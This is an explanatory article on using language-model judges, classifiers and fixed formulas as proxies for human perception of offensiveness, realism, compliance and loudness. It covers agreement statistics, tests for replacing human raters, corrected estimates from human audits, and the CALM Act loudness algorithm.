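# Using Models to Judge What People Would Perceive: Resemblance, Realism, Offensiveness and Persuasiveness in AI Audits and Law

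## What it means for a model to judge human perception

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that, under the European Union's AI Act, content made or altered by AI can count as a deep fake only if it "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A website can enforce a 10 MB limit by reading the size of each file, but no property of an image file determines whether it meets this condition. That depends on who sees the image, what they know and how closely they look.

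A perception criterion is a legal or policy test whose answer depends on how people see, hear, read or react to something, such as whether a remark offends or whether two songs sound alike. Traditionally, applying such a test means asking a jury, a survey sample or a panel of paid raters. That is slow and expensive, and an auditor with a million images to check cannot do it. Auditors, companies and litigants therefore increasingly use a proxy, an automated measure that replaces the human judgment. To evaluate a proxy, one has to know whose perception decides the matter under the rule (the reference audience) and how those people judge. The human judgments used to check a proxy are its human benchmark.

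### Whose perception counts

Some rules depend on what most people perceive. Others depend on what a particular group perceives, such as children or another audience the speaker could have foreseen. Still others depend on what a hypothetical person with certain qualities ought to perceive, regardless of what real people perceive.

The American test for obscenity combines the first and the last of these. In Pope v. Illinois (1987), the Supreme Court held that jurors should apply their community's standards when deciding whether a work appeals to prurient interest and is patently offensive. To judge its value, they must ask whether a reasonable person would find any, because ideas do not need majority approval to deserve protection. Even a perfect opinion poll of the county could therefore easily mislead jurors about value, though it would help them judge offensiveness.

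According to recital 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), on unfair commercial practices, the "average consumer" test in European consumer law "is not a statistical test", and national courts must use their own judgment to determine how that consumer would typically react. When a trader aims a practice at a particular group, Article 5 replaces the average consumer with the average member of that group. The AI Act's transparency rules also differ on whose perception counts. A provider need not tell users that they are dealing with an AI system if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". For deep fakes, however, the European Commission rejects the hypothetical average person and considers the whole foreseeable audience.

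A model that predicts the average answer can serve a rule about most people, but it can be wrong under a rule that protects a particular group. Suppose that 100 people watch an AI-made video, and 4 of the 80 younger viewers and 12 of the 20 pensioners believe it is real. The video fooled only 16 of the 100, so a model that predicts the majority's reaction correctly returns "would not appear authentic" under a rule about most people. Under a rule that protects pensioners, the same answer is wrong because most of them believed the video, and making the model better at predicting the overall average would not correct it.

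A standard based on a person with specified qualities, such as a reasonably observant user, raises a different difficulty. If a chatbot discloses what it is in a line of text that most users skip, ratings from users would show that most of them thought they were talking to a human. But whether a reasonably observant user would have read the line depends partly on how much care the law expects of people, which can't be determined from ratings, however many are collected. Facts about the audience still matter (the Commission tells providers to consider their users' age and digital literacy), but a model trained on reactions learns to predict what people notice, which may be more or less than the law expects of them.

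### Formulas, classifiers and model judges

The oldest kind of proxy is a fixed formula. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, gives the examples of BLEU and ROUGE, which score a machine translation or a summary by comparing its words with those of a human-written version. Anyone can recompute such a score and get the same number, but a good paraphrase that shares few words with the human version scores badly.

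A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to use each of 316 phrases about physical appearance to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person. They trained a language model on the 14,706 ratings. Its predictions correlated at 0.76 with human ratings that they had held back from training (1 is a perfect correlation, 0 is none).

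The third kind of proxy, the model judge, needs no labelled examples. It is a large language model (LLM), or a model that also takes in images, prompted to apply a criterion and return a label or score. Wan and colleagues put their question to 16 language models. The models' ratings reproduced part of the human pattern but covered a narrower range than people's ratings, and the models declined to answer disproportionately often about non-binary people. Researchers usually call the method "LLM-as-a-judge". Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that the phrase typically refers to a model grading other models' output, but they use it for any labelling of texts or images that people traditionally did.

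A model judge is given a criterion, a rubric and an item, and returns a label. The criterion is the question, such as whether a comment is offensive. The rubric explains what counts as offensive and what each point on the scale means. The item is the comment itself. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, used a typical arrangement, in which the prompt contained a question, a text and five lettered options running from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". They used the probability the model assigned to each letter, rather than its single answer, to predict the spread of opinion on each text.

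The criterion is part of the prompt, so an auditor can change it by rewriting a sentence, whereas a classifier would need new labelled examples. The prompt's wording and layout then become part of the measuring instrument. Dussert had four small models apply yes-or-no checklists, based on AI, privacy, security and accessibility rules, to 49 cases. The models agreed with the annotated answers 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, so these scores don't show how well the best current judges would perform. Anyone who relies on a model judge should still test for the effect of question order.

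### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. *LLJ Cards* (2026) uses a more careful definition of validity from the social sciences, in which a judge's scores are valid when people can meaningfully interpret them in relation to the concept being assessed.

Reliability is the easier of the two to demonstrate, but a reliable judge can still miss what it is meant to detect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a merely reliable judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They asked seven model judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the substance, for example by deleting a hedge or widening the population that a claim covered. Human annotators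 confirmed which way each substantive edit should move the verdict. With every judge adjusted to be steady under stylistic edits, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of those edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. A judge of offensiveness could have the same flaw if it returns identical labels every day because it responds to swear words, but misses politely worded insults.

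Using a better model does not always fix the problem. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents in which a judge was supposed to count the falsehoods that agents asserted. The judge instead counted every statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was reporting a teammate's mistake. The labels of three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored them in the original way, because the question itself was faulty. It is easy to make the same kind of mistake with perception criteria. "Is this image photorealistic?" is close to "would it appear authentic?", but a photorealistic image may fool nobody in a setting where viewers expect special effects.

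### Agreement beyond chance

We need to know how much people agree with each other before we can judge whether a proxy agrees with them. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items that two raters label alike, but it overstates agreement when one label is rare. Suppose two raters read the same 100 comments and each marks 10 as offensive, with 5 in common. They agree on 90% of the comments, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them marked as offensive.

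| | Second rater: offensive | Second rater: not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: offensive | 5 | 5 |
| First rater: not offensive | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 comments, or 90%. But two people who each marked 10 comments at random would both choose "offensive" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both choose "not offensive" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance alone yields 82%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the raters actually fill:

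κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A rater who marked nothing as offensive would also match the first rater on 90 comments out of 100, but the kappa would be exactly 0. For scales with several steps, a weighted version of kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

Real raters, too, can agree only moderately with one another. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images, and the weighted kappa between pairs of them averaged 0.531. The model judge scored between 0.532 and 0.581 against each person, and 0.729 against the majority of the four. Any decent rater will agree more closely with a majority than with an individual, because a majority is less noisy, so comparing 0.729 with 0.531 exaggerates the judge's lead. A fairer comparison uses correlations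 with average ratings. The judge's correlation with the average of all four people was 0.698, while each person's correlation with the average of the other three ranged from 0.587 to 0.657. The judge is still ahead, but by much less, and it had a slight advantage because its reference averaged four people instead of three.

### The noise ceiling

If raters disagree, the average of a small group depends partly on chance, so even a perfect prediction of what the whole population thinks would sometimes miss that average. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement any proxy could reach with a given set of ratings.

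Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, estimated such a ceiling for a system that steers pedestrians towards streets that feel safe. They collected 3,669 ratings of 494 street photographs from Huddersfield, in northern England. Two people rating the same photograph differed by an average of 1.17 points on a five-point scale. The team split each image's raters at random into two halves, averaged each half's ratings and found a correlation of 0.356 between the two sets of averages across all the images. Averages from half the raters are less reliable than averages from all of them, so the team applied a standard adjustment, the Spearman–Brown correction. This raised the figure to 0.525, an estimate of the reliability of the full averages.

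The ceiling is the square root of that reliability, because a proxy's correlation with the observed averages equals its correlation with the true averages, which is at most 1, multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Parkinson and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.737, although the square root of 0.525 is about 0.725. Their classifier reached 0.262, a little over a third of either figure, so noise among the raters explains only part of why it fell short of 1.

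The ceiling rises with the number of raters. Parkinson and colleagues estimate it at about 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. It is also specific to the people who supplied the ratings, so a proxy that came close to it would match Huddersfield's raters but might do worse with other people.

Agreement between two individuals is usually lower than the ceiling, though researchers often treat them as the same. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that the gap widens as raters become noisier. Wan and colleagues report both figures, one for a typical single rater and one for an ideal model. Ceilings can also reveal a proxy's own weakness. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), the best model at predicting how pictures make viewers feel reached at least 98% of the ceiling for disgust, sadness and joy. It reached only 56–68% for arousal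 (how stirred up the viewer is), so disagreement among viewers could not fully explain the shortfall.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

Sensitivity and specificity describe a judge's errors when the label is yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. If the first rater in the table above is the standard, the second has a sensitivity of 5 out of 10, or 50%, and a specificity of 85 out of 90, or about 94%. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged items that are true cases, and is low if either is low. Here both are 50%, so F1 is 0.5. The F1 calculation leaves out the 85 comments that neither rater flagged.

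These errors distort any total an auditor reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If 100 of 1,000 comments are offensive, this judge catches 90 of them but also flags 270 of the 900 harmless ones. The auditor would report that 36% of comments are offensive when the true share is 10%. If the auditor knows the error rates, an old formula from epidemiology recovers the true share: (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In this case that is 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%.

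The correction has little information to use when the judge's sensitivity is very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that detected roughly a fifth of the kinds of fault it was meant to find in AI agents handling transactions. A reported rate near zero from such a judge is almost no evidence that the true rate is low.

F1 can also mislead because it depends on how common the cases are. A judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to recognise similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. It identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, for an F1 of 0.91. If only one pair in a hundred were similar, the same error rates would produce more than three false alarms for every correct find, and F1 would drop to about 0.35. Calderon and colleagues add that there is no accepted F1 threshold for justifying the replacement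 of human raters.

All of these quantities presuppose a right answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they assume that people don't disagree or that an agreed procedure has resolved their disagreement. This assumption matters a great deal when the criterion is perception, because a judge's sensitivity can't be measured until someone decides whose reaction makes a comment a true case.

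### Noise, or a real difference

Some disagreement among raters is error. People misread instructions, get tired or click the wrong box, and the right remedy is to average over more raters. Other disagreement would remain however careful the raters were, because people do react differently. Averaging then removes the differences that a rule about a particular group is meant to detect. Raw ratings contain both kinds of disagreement, and separating them requires assumptions. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) fits a separate error rate for each rater and finds that the supposed human ceiling changes substantially with the choice of estimator.

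Occhipinti and colleagues give a small example of how an average can hide disagreement. Four men and four women rated the same online comment for offensiveness on a five-point scale. The men all chose the second or third point. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle, and one found it very offensive. On a scale from 0 to 1, both groups average 0.375, so a proxy that returned 0.375 would look equally accurate for each. Eight people are far too few to draw conclusions about men and women, but applying a rule based on the most offended reader's reaction would require the full range of ratings.

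The team then compared the predictions of 23 openly downloadable models with 43,402 human judgments of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. When the prompt named no group, the models generally came closest to the judgments of White and college-educated raters, so a model used as a generic reader is likely to reflect those raters more than others. Among models trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use, naming a group in the prompt often made the predictions less accurate for that group. Telling these models to answer as a Black rater moved their predictions further from the judgments of actual Black raters, most of all on offensiveness. Black raters had scored the comments 0.052 above the overall average on the 0-to-1 scale, but the instruction raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but asking for a woman's view raised the models'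 scores by 0.039. The models appear to have relied on a stereotype of how sensitive each group is. All the texts were in English, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters. Newer or larger models may do better, although within this set size made no difference to how well a model adopted a group's view. Occhipinti and colleagues advise against using such prompts instead of recruiting raters from the groups in question.

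## Testing a model judge against human raters

An auditor who wants a model to label a million comments can first have people label a hundred of them and compare their labels with the model's. How to use the comparison depends on whether the auditor needs a reliable label for each comment or only an overall figure, such as the share of comments that people find offensive.

Model judges became popular after Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench in 2023. Its raters, human or model, compare two chatbots' answers to a user. Random errors on single conversations tend to average out when the aim is to rank chatbots, but systematic errors do not, and researchers have documented several.

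### Biases in model judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) summarises surveys that describe model judges favouring longer answers and giving too much weight to the order in which options appear. Using a larger model does not by itself remove these biases. An auditor can easily detect order effects, such as those in Dussert's small models, by presenting every pair of options in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Length bias is harder to isolate because longer answers often contain more information, so the auditor has to pad some answers with text that adds none.

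The evidence on whether model judges prefer their own writing is mixed. Dussert cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025) with 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which models assessing job applications favoured those written by a model from their own family. The reported bias ranged from 67% to 82%, and GPT-4o's was the largest. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) found almost no such effect when models judged whether a chatbot had refused to help with research misconduct. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classed 0.98 percentage points more of OpenAI models' answers as refusals than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did. For Anthropic models' answers, the difference was 0.10 points. The results may differ because whether a chatbot refused is close to a matter of fact, while choosing the better application can depend more on taste in style.

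### The Alternative Annotator Test

The Alternative Annotator Test of Calderon and colleagues compares the model with the people it would replace, instead of setting a threshold such as "a kappa of at least 0.6". It leaves out one human rater and checks whether the model matches the remaining raters about as well as that person did. The test needs at least three human raters, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

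Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and the model each label the same 100 comments as offensive or harmless. The auditor first uses Ben's and Cara's labels as the standard for judging Ann and the model. For each comment, Ann and the model each score one point for every label they match. If Ben, Cara and the model marked a comment as offensive and Ann did not, the model scores 2 and Ann scores 0. For ratings on a numerical scale, the score depends instead on how far each rating is from Ben's and Cara's.

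Suppose the model scores higher than Ann on 10 comments, Ann scores higher on 14, and they tie on the other 76. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Ann on 86% of the comments, and Ann does at least as well as the model on 90%. The model is slightly behind but much cheaper, so the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from Ann's figure. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for students or trained workers, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

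A t-test then checks whether the model's 86% is significantly higher than Ann's 90% minus the allowance. Each comment counts as 1 if Ann did better, −1 if the model did better and 0 for a tie. The mean of these values is 0.04 and their standard deviation is about 0.49. If Ann is an expert:

t = (0.04 − 0.2) / (0.49 / √100) ≈ −3.3

This gives a p-value below 0.001, so the model wins against Ann. If she is a crowd worker, the allowance is 0.1, which gives a t of about −1.2 and a p-value of about 0.11, so the model does not win. Because the choice of allowance can reverse the result on the same labels, auditors should choose and justify it before they see the data.

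The auditor repeats the procedure leaving out Ben, and then Cara. Running three tests increases the risk that the model will win one by luck. The tests also depend on each other, because each rater's labels are part of the standard for the other two. Calderon and colleagues therefore apthe Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which allows for this dependence. With three raters, a model that wins against exactly two of them needs p-values of about 0.018 or lower in both tests, instead of the usual 0.05. The model passes if its winning rate, the share of raters it beats, is at least 0.5. To choose between judges, Calderon and colleagues prefer a finer measure, which averages the model's first figure (86% in Ann's case) over all the raters.

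They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets. On one of these nine, a set of ratings of summaries, models passed only when the prompt included four worked examples. No model passed on the MT-Bench comparisons, where GPT-4o matched the majority of the experts 68% of the time but, with a plain prompt, did not win against any of the three experts. Results also varied within datasets. In describing skin lesions, models passed on colour but struggled with shape, so passing on one criterion is little evidence that a model will pass on another.

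### What a pass proves

Passing the test shows that, on items like those in the sample, the model predicts the other raters about as well as one more rater would, with some leeway because the model costs less. It does not show that the model is more accurate than people, and comparing the model with the raters cannot reveal any mistakes they share.

A model can pass without telling good items from bad ones. In the summary dataset, human raters gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The only model that passed on this criterion was Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores. Across the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings. Most of the other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time. An auditor looking for the rare inconsistent summary would get little help from the model that passed. Calderon and colleagues suggest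 giving more weight to rare labels in such cases.

Choosing poor raters makes the test easier for a model to pass, because the model is compared with them. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well their raters agree, and to give the model only a small allowance if agreement is low.

Another limitation matters more for perception criteria. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test returns the majority's label on every item. They also point out that often only one sensitive rater, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises that a comment is offensive. The ideal judge would label such a comment inoffensive every time, even under a rule that protects the rater's group.

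### Comparing panels with and without a model

The Alternative Annotator Test needs raters who have each labelled many of the same items. Crowd workers often label a few items and leave, and many datasets do not record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a test that avoids these problems by comparing whole panels. Of its 20 datasets, 11 did not meet the requirements of earlier tests.

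The procedure randomly samples items with replacement and takes three human labels for each, which form the human panel. It then creates a mixed panel by replacing one of the three labels for each item, chosen at random, with the model's label. It measures agreement within each panel by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters and with missing labels. Repeating the draw hundreds of times shows how much the difference between the panels depends on chance. The model passes if the mixed panel's agreement plus a margin is higher than the human panel's agreement in at least 95% of the draws.

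The default margin is a tenth of the human panel's disagreement. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.40, its disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06, so the mixed panel's alpha must be at least 0.34. In simulations with 200 items and known right answers, the test accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on real data. With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each pairing raised this to 95. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on hate speech or persuasiveness. On persuasiveness, the human panel's alpha was 0.31, and putting a model on the panel reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.18. Gemini 3.1 Pro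 passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method but failed on hate speech and persuasiveness, so a generally capable model can still be a poor judge of a particular kind of reaction.

If people barely agree with one another, a model's labels can't lower their agreement much. In the simulations, even random labels began to pass the test once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

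Omar and colleagues also checked whether models that passed overall would fail within particular groups of raters. In a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, four models passed when the panels were drawn from all the raters. The team then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three models failed among Latinx raters. An auditor applying a rule about a particular audience should use this group-level test, which requires at least three ratings per item from each group. For studies of disagreement itself, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version. A model also fails this version if it makes the panel much more consistent, because it would then be hiding real differences between people.

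### Estimating a total with a random human audit

An auditor who needs only a total can use a judge that would fail these tests. The model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the auditor uses the sample to correct the model's total. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimated average is the average of all the model's labels plus the average difference between the human and model labels in the sample.

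Suppose a model marks 35% of 10,000 comments as offensive. People check a random 500 and find 150 of them offensive, while the model had marked 170 of the same 500. The model overstated the share by 20 out of 500, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 31%.

This works even if the judge is biased, because the bias cancels out. If the model wrongly marked every comment containing a swear word, its total and its excess over the human labels in the sample would rise by the same amount on average, and the method subtracts one from the other. Unlike a correction based on sensitivity and specificity, the method does not require the auditor to know the judge's error rates in advance.

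A better judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that in the sample above the model missed 15 offensive comments and marked 35 harmless ones as offensive. The 95% margin of error is then about 2.7 percentage points, compared with about 4 points using the 500 human labels alone. If the judge is bad enough, the simple version of the method gives a wider margin than the human labels alone, but the estimate is still unbiased.

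An audit can give some items a higher chance of selection than others. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) set the chance separately for each item, so that people label more of the items where their answers are hard to predict. Every item must have some chance of being audited, and the auditor must fix that chance before seeing the human label. To correct for the unequal chances, audited items count for more if they were less likely to be chosen.

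For a single item, the calculation in its basic form goes as follows. Suppose that a model gives a comment a score of 0.8 for offensiveness, that a person would label it harmless (0), and that it has a 1 in 4 chance of an audit. Without an audit, the comment contributes the model's 0.8 to the total. With one, it contributes the model's score plus the human correction divided by the chance of an audit:

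0.8 + (0 − 0.8) / 0.25 = −2.4

The average contribution is (0.75 × 0.8) + (0.25 × −2.4) = 0, which equals the human label. The result would be the same if the model had given the comment a score of 0.1 or 0.99. The estimate is correct on average, however good or bad the judge is, because the items that people check are chosen at random with known probabilities.

The method of Gao and colleagues also lets auditors stop collecting labels whenever they like. An auditor who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every batch of labels, and stops when it looks narrow enough, will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues instead set up an imaginary bet against each possible value of the total, on terms that would be fair if that value were true. They rule out a value once the bet against it has grown to 20 times the original stake. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance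 of ever growing that much, so the interval remains valid whenever the auditor stops.

On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. The paper also simulated three judges and made them worse in several ways, such as by shifting all their scores upwards or reversing their response to part of the evidence on about 8% of the items. The intervals still contained the true value at the stated rate.

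The guarantee covers only the total, so a court cannot use it to decide whether one particular comment is offensive. It also assumes that the mix of items stays the same during the audit and that the human labels are correct. If the auditor recruits raters from the wrong audience, the method will precisely estimate that audience's views rather than those of the relevant one.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

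A human label can mislead even when it comes from the right person. Raters sometimes think two labels are defensible and choose one only because the form requires it. Luke Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this problem rating indeterminacy.

Forcing raters to choose a single label can lead an auditor to select the wrong judge. Suppose that 80 of 100 comments have one clear answer, while the other 20 could reasonably count as either offensive or harmless. The raters give the writer the benefit of the doubt and mark all 20 as harmless. Judge A also marks the 20 as harmless, but gets 10 of the clear comments wrong. Judge B marks the 20 as offensive and gets only 2 of the clear comments wrong. Judge A agrees with the raters on 90 comments and Judge B on 78, so an auditor who relies on agreement would select Judge A, even though it makes more clear errors.

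| | Clear comments labelled correctly (of 80) | Label for the 20 ambiguous comments | Matches with the raters' single labels (of 100) | Matches with any defensible label (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | Harmless | 90 | 90 |
| Judge B | 78 | Offensive | 78 | 98 |

An auditor who looks only at the single labels will choose Judge A, which makes five times as many real mistakes. Recruiting more raters would not help if they all resolve doubtful cases the same way.

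A better approach is to have raters mark every label they could defend, then apply the legal rule to their answers. Single labels do not provide enough information to determine which judge better fits a given rule. If the rule covers any comment that a reader could reasonably find offensive, the 20 ambiguous comments count as offensive, and Judge B is right on 98 comments while Judge A is right on 70. If the rule covers only comments with no reasonable harmless reading, the 20 count as harmless, and Judge A is right on 90 while Judge B is right on 78.

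### Judges of legal compliance

Auditors have also begun to use model judges to assess whether a company complies with a statute, which is a legal judgment rather than a perception. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested how well models assess compliance with the EU's AI Act. Little real technical documentation is public, so they had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam proctoring. For two thirds of the excerpts, they steered the model towards describing a breach of one of five articles of the Act, which cover matters such as risk management and human oversight. Six people with legal training then scored the excerpts for probability of compliance, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with three people scoring each excerpt.

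The experts' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.651. A strict annotator and a lenient one caused much of the disagreement, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. One excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

Ten models then scored the same excerpts. Their weighted kappa with the median expert score ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's scores were within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. A median is easier to match than a single expert's score, so a fairer test would compare Gemini and each expert with the remaining experts, as the Alternative Annotator Test does. Real documents, in which nobody has planted a violation, may also be harder to assess.

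Some models scored the excerpts too generously. o3 mini gave 54.2% of them a higher score than the median expert did and 1.7% a lower score, so a company that used it to check its own paperwork would often get a more favourable assessment than a lawyer would give. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its scores became less generous, but it did worse on their other measures of agreement.

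Karp and colleagues found that a model judge was much more generous in a Polish exam. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes, must write a judgment on a case study and score at least 50 out of 100 to pass. Three models wrote judgments under exam conditions, and the official examining committee marked them. The researchers then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o to mark, along with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

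| Writer of the paper | Committee's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Committee's mark for legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o hardly distinguished between the papers, so subtracting a fixed number of points from its marks would not fix them. Its best and worst totals were 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee, and it ranked Claude's paper above GPT-4.1's. Its marks were much closer to the committee's on style and language, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 out of 10 and GPT-4o gave each paper 8. GPT-4o seems to have rewarded text that reads like a judgment. The committee had the same first impression but changed its mind after checking the reasoning. A single test with three papers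 and a judge that is now several generations old is weak evidence about the best current models, but it was enough to rule out GPT-4o as a marker for this exam.

### Agreement between judges

Auditors sometimes check one model judge against another, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. The two judges used by Meguimtsop and colleagues had a kappa of 0.942 with each other on 20,548 chatbot answers. On a sample of 1,000 answers that three people had also labelled, the judges had kappas of 0.857 and 0.868 with the human consensus, while pairs of people had kappas of 0.852 to 0.894. The judges did well, but an auditor who knew only their kappa with each other would have overestimated how closely they matched people.

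High agreement can also mean that judges share the same errors. Suppose two judges each label 90% of yes-or-no items correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of the items, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they make exactly the same errors, they will agree on every item and still be wrong on 10%. Gao and colleagues note that the errors of different language models are often highly correlated, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who judged independently.

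Dussert proposes sending an item to a person whenever a panel of judges disagrees about it. This is a reasonable way to find hard cases, but it misses errors that all the judges share. Finding those errors requires people to check some of the items on which all the judges agree. Focusing on disagreements is also an inefficient way to estimate a total. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, audits that did so needed more human labels to reach a given precision than audits that chose items at random.

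## Loudness and readability: formulas written into law

Legislators relied on proxies for perception long before language models existed. In the United States, one formula determines whether a television advertisement is too loud, and many states use another to help decide whether an insurance policy is readable enough to sell. Under these laws, the formula's result is the legal test, whereas an auditor who uses a model judge is trying to find out what people would perceive.

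### How the loudness formula works

Broadcasters' traditional level meters are a poor guide to how loud something sounds. TV Technology's *The New Commercial Loudness Law* explains that sound that swings the needle between the top and bottom of the scale can seem much quieter than the same material compressed to keep the needle at the top, though an engineer might describe both as "zero" levels. The CBS loudness meter, developed from 1960s research, partly accounted for this, but no legislature or regulator adopted it.

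In the *Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation Act* (2010), or CALM Act, Congress ordered the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make binding an industry document, the Advanced Television Systems Committee (ATSC) recommended practice A/85, and "any successor thereto". Congress set no loudness limit of its own. The FCC's rules, which took effect in December 2012, require television stations and cable and satellite operators to keep an advertisement's average loudness no higher than that of the surrounding programme.

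A/85 bases its measurements on BS.1770, an algorithm from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The current version is the ITU's *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023).

The algorithm first applies two frequency filters, a combination engineers call K-weighting. One imitates the acoustic effect of the listener's head, modeled as a rigid sphere, and boosts high frequencies by about 4 decibels (dB). The other reduces the deepest bass, which contributes less to perceived loudness than one would expect from its energy.

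Next comes averaging. For each audio channel, the algorithm squares the filtered signal and takes the mean over time, which gives the channel's average energy, z. It then adds the channels together, giving each a weight, G. The front channels have a weight of 1 and the surround channels 1.41, because sounds from behind can seem louder. The algorithm ignores the separate channel for low-frequency effects. Finally, it converts the total to a decibel scale:

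loudness = −0.691 + 10 × log₁₀(G₁z₁ + G₂z₂ + …)

The unit of loudness is the LKFS. Turning a sound up by 1 dB raises the reading by 1 LKFS. An increase of 3 dB doubles the sound's energy, and 10 dB multiplies it by ten.

With a plain average, an advertisement that was silent for 15 of its 30 seconds could play the other 15 seconds 3 dB louder than an advertisement with constant sound and still have the same average. The algorithm therefore uses gating, which leaves quiet passages out of the calculation. It divides the sound into overlapping blocks of 0.4 seconds and discards any block at or below −70 LKFS, which is close to silence. It then averages the remaining blocks and discards any that are at least 10 dB below that average (at or below −34 LKFS if the average is −24). The reading is the average of the blocks that are left.

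### The listening tests behind BS.1770

The ITU describes three listening tests. Participants heard clips of music, drama, sport, news, sound effects and advertisements, most of them from real broadcasts. They could switch instantly between each clip and a recording of a woman speaking English, which played at a typical level for watching television at home. They turned each clip up or down in steps of 0.25 dB until it sounded as loud as the speech. The adjustment measured how loud the clip had seemed.

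| Test | Listeners | Clips | Correlation between formula and listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97, at five sites around the world | 96 mono | 0.979 |
| Second | 20 | 96 mono | 0.985 |
| Third | 20 | 144 mono, stereo and multichannel | 0.980 |
| All three | | 336 | 0.977 |

The second test was a response to critics. In the first round of research, a simple forerunner of the algorithm had performed at least as well as ten commercial meters, some of which contained detailed models of human hearing. Some of the losing developers suspected that the range of clips was too narrow, so the researchers invited them to submit sounds that would be harder for the simple formula, and two did. The final algorithm's correlation was slightly higher on the new set than on the first.

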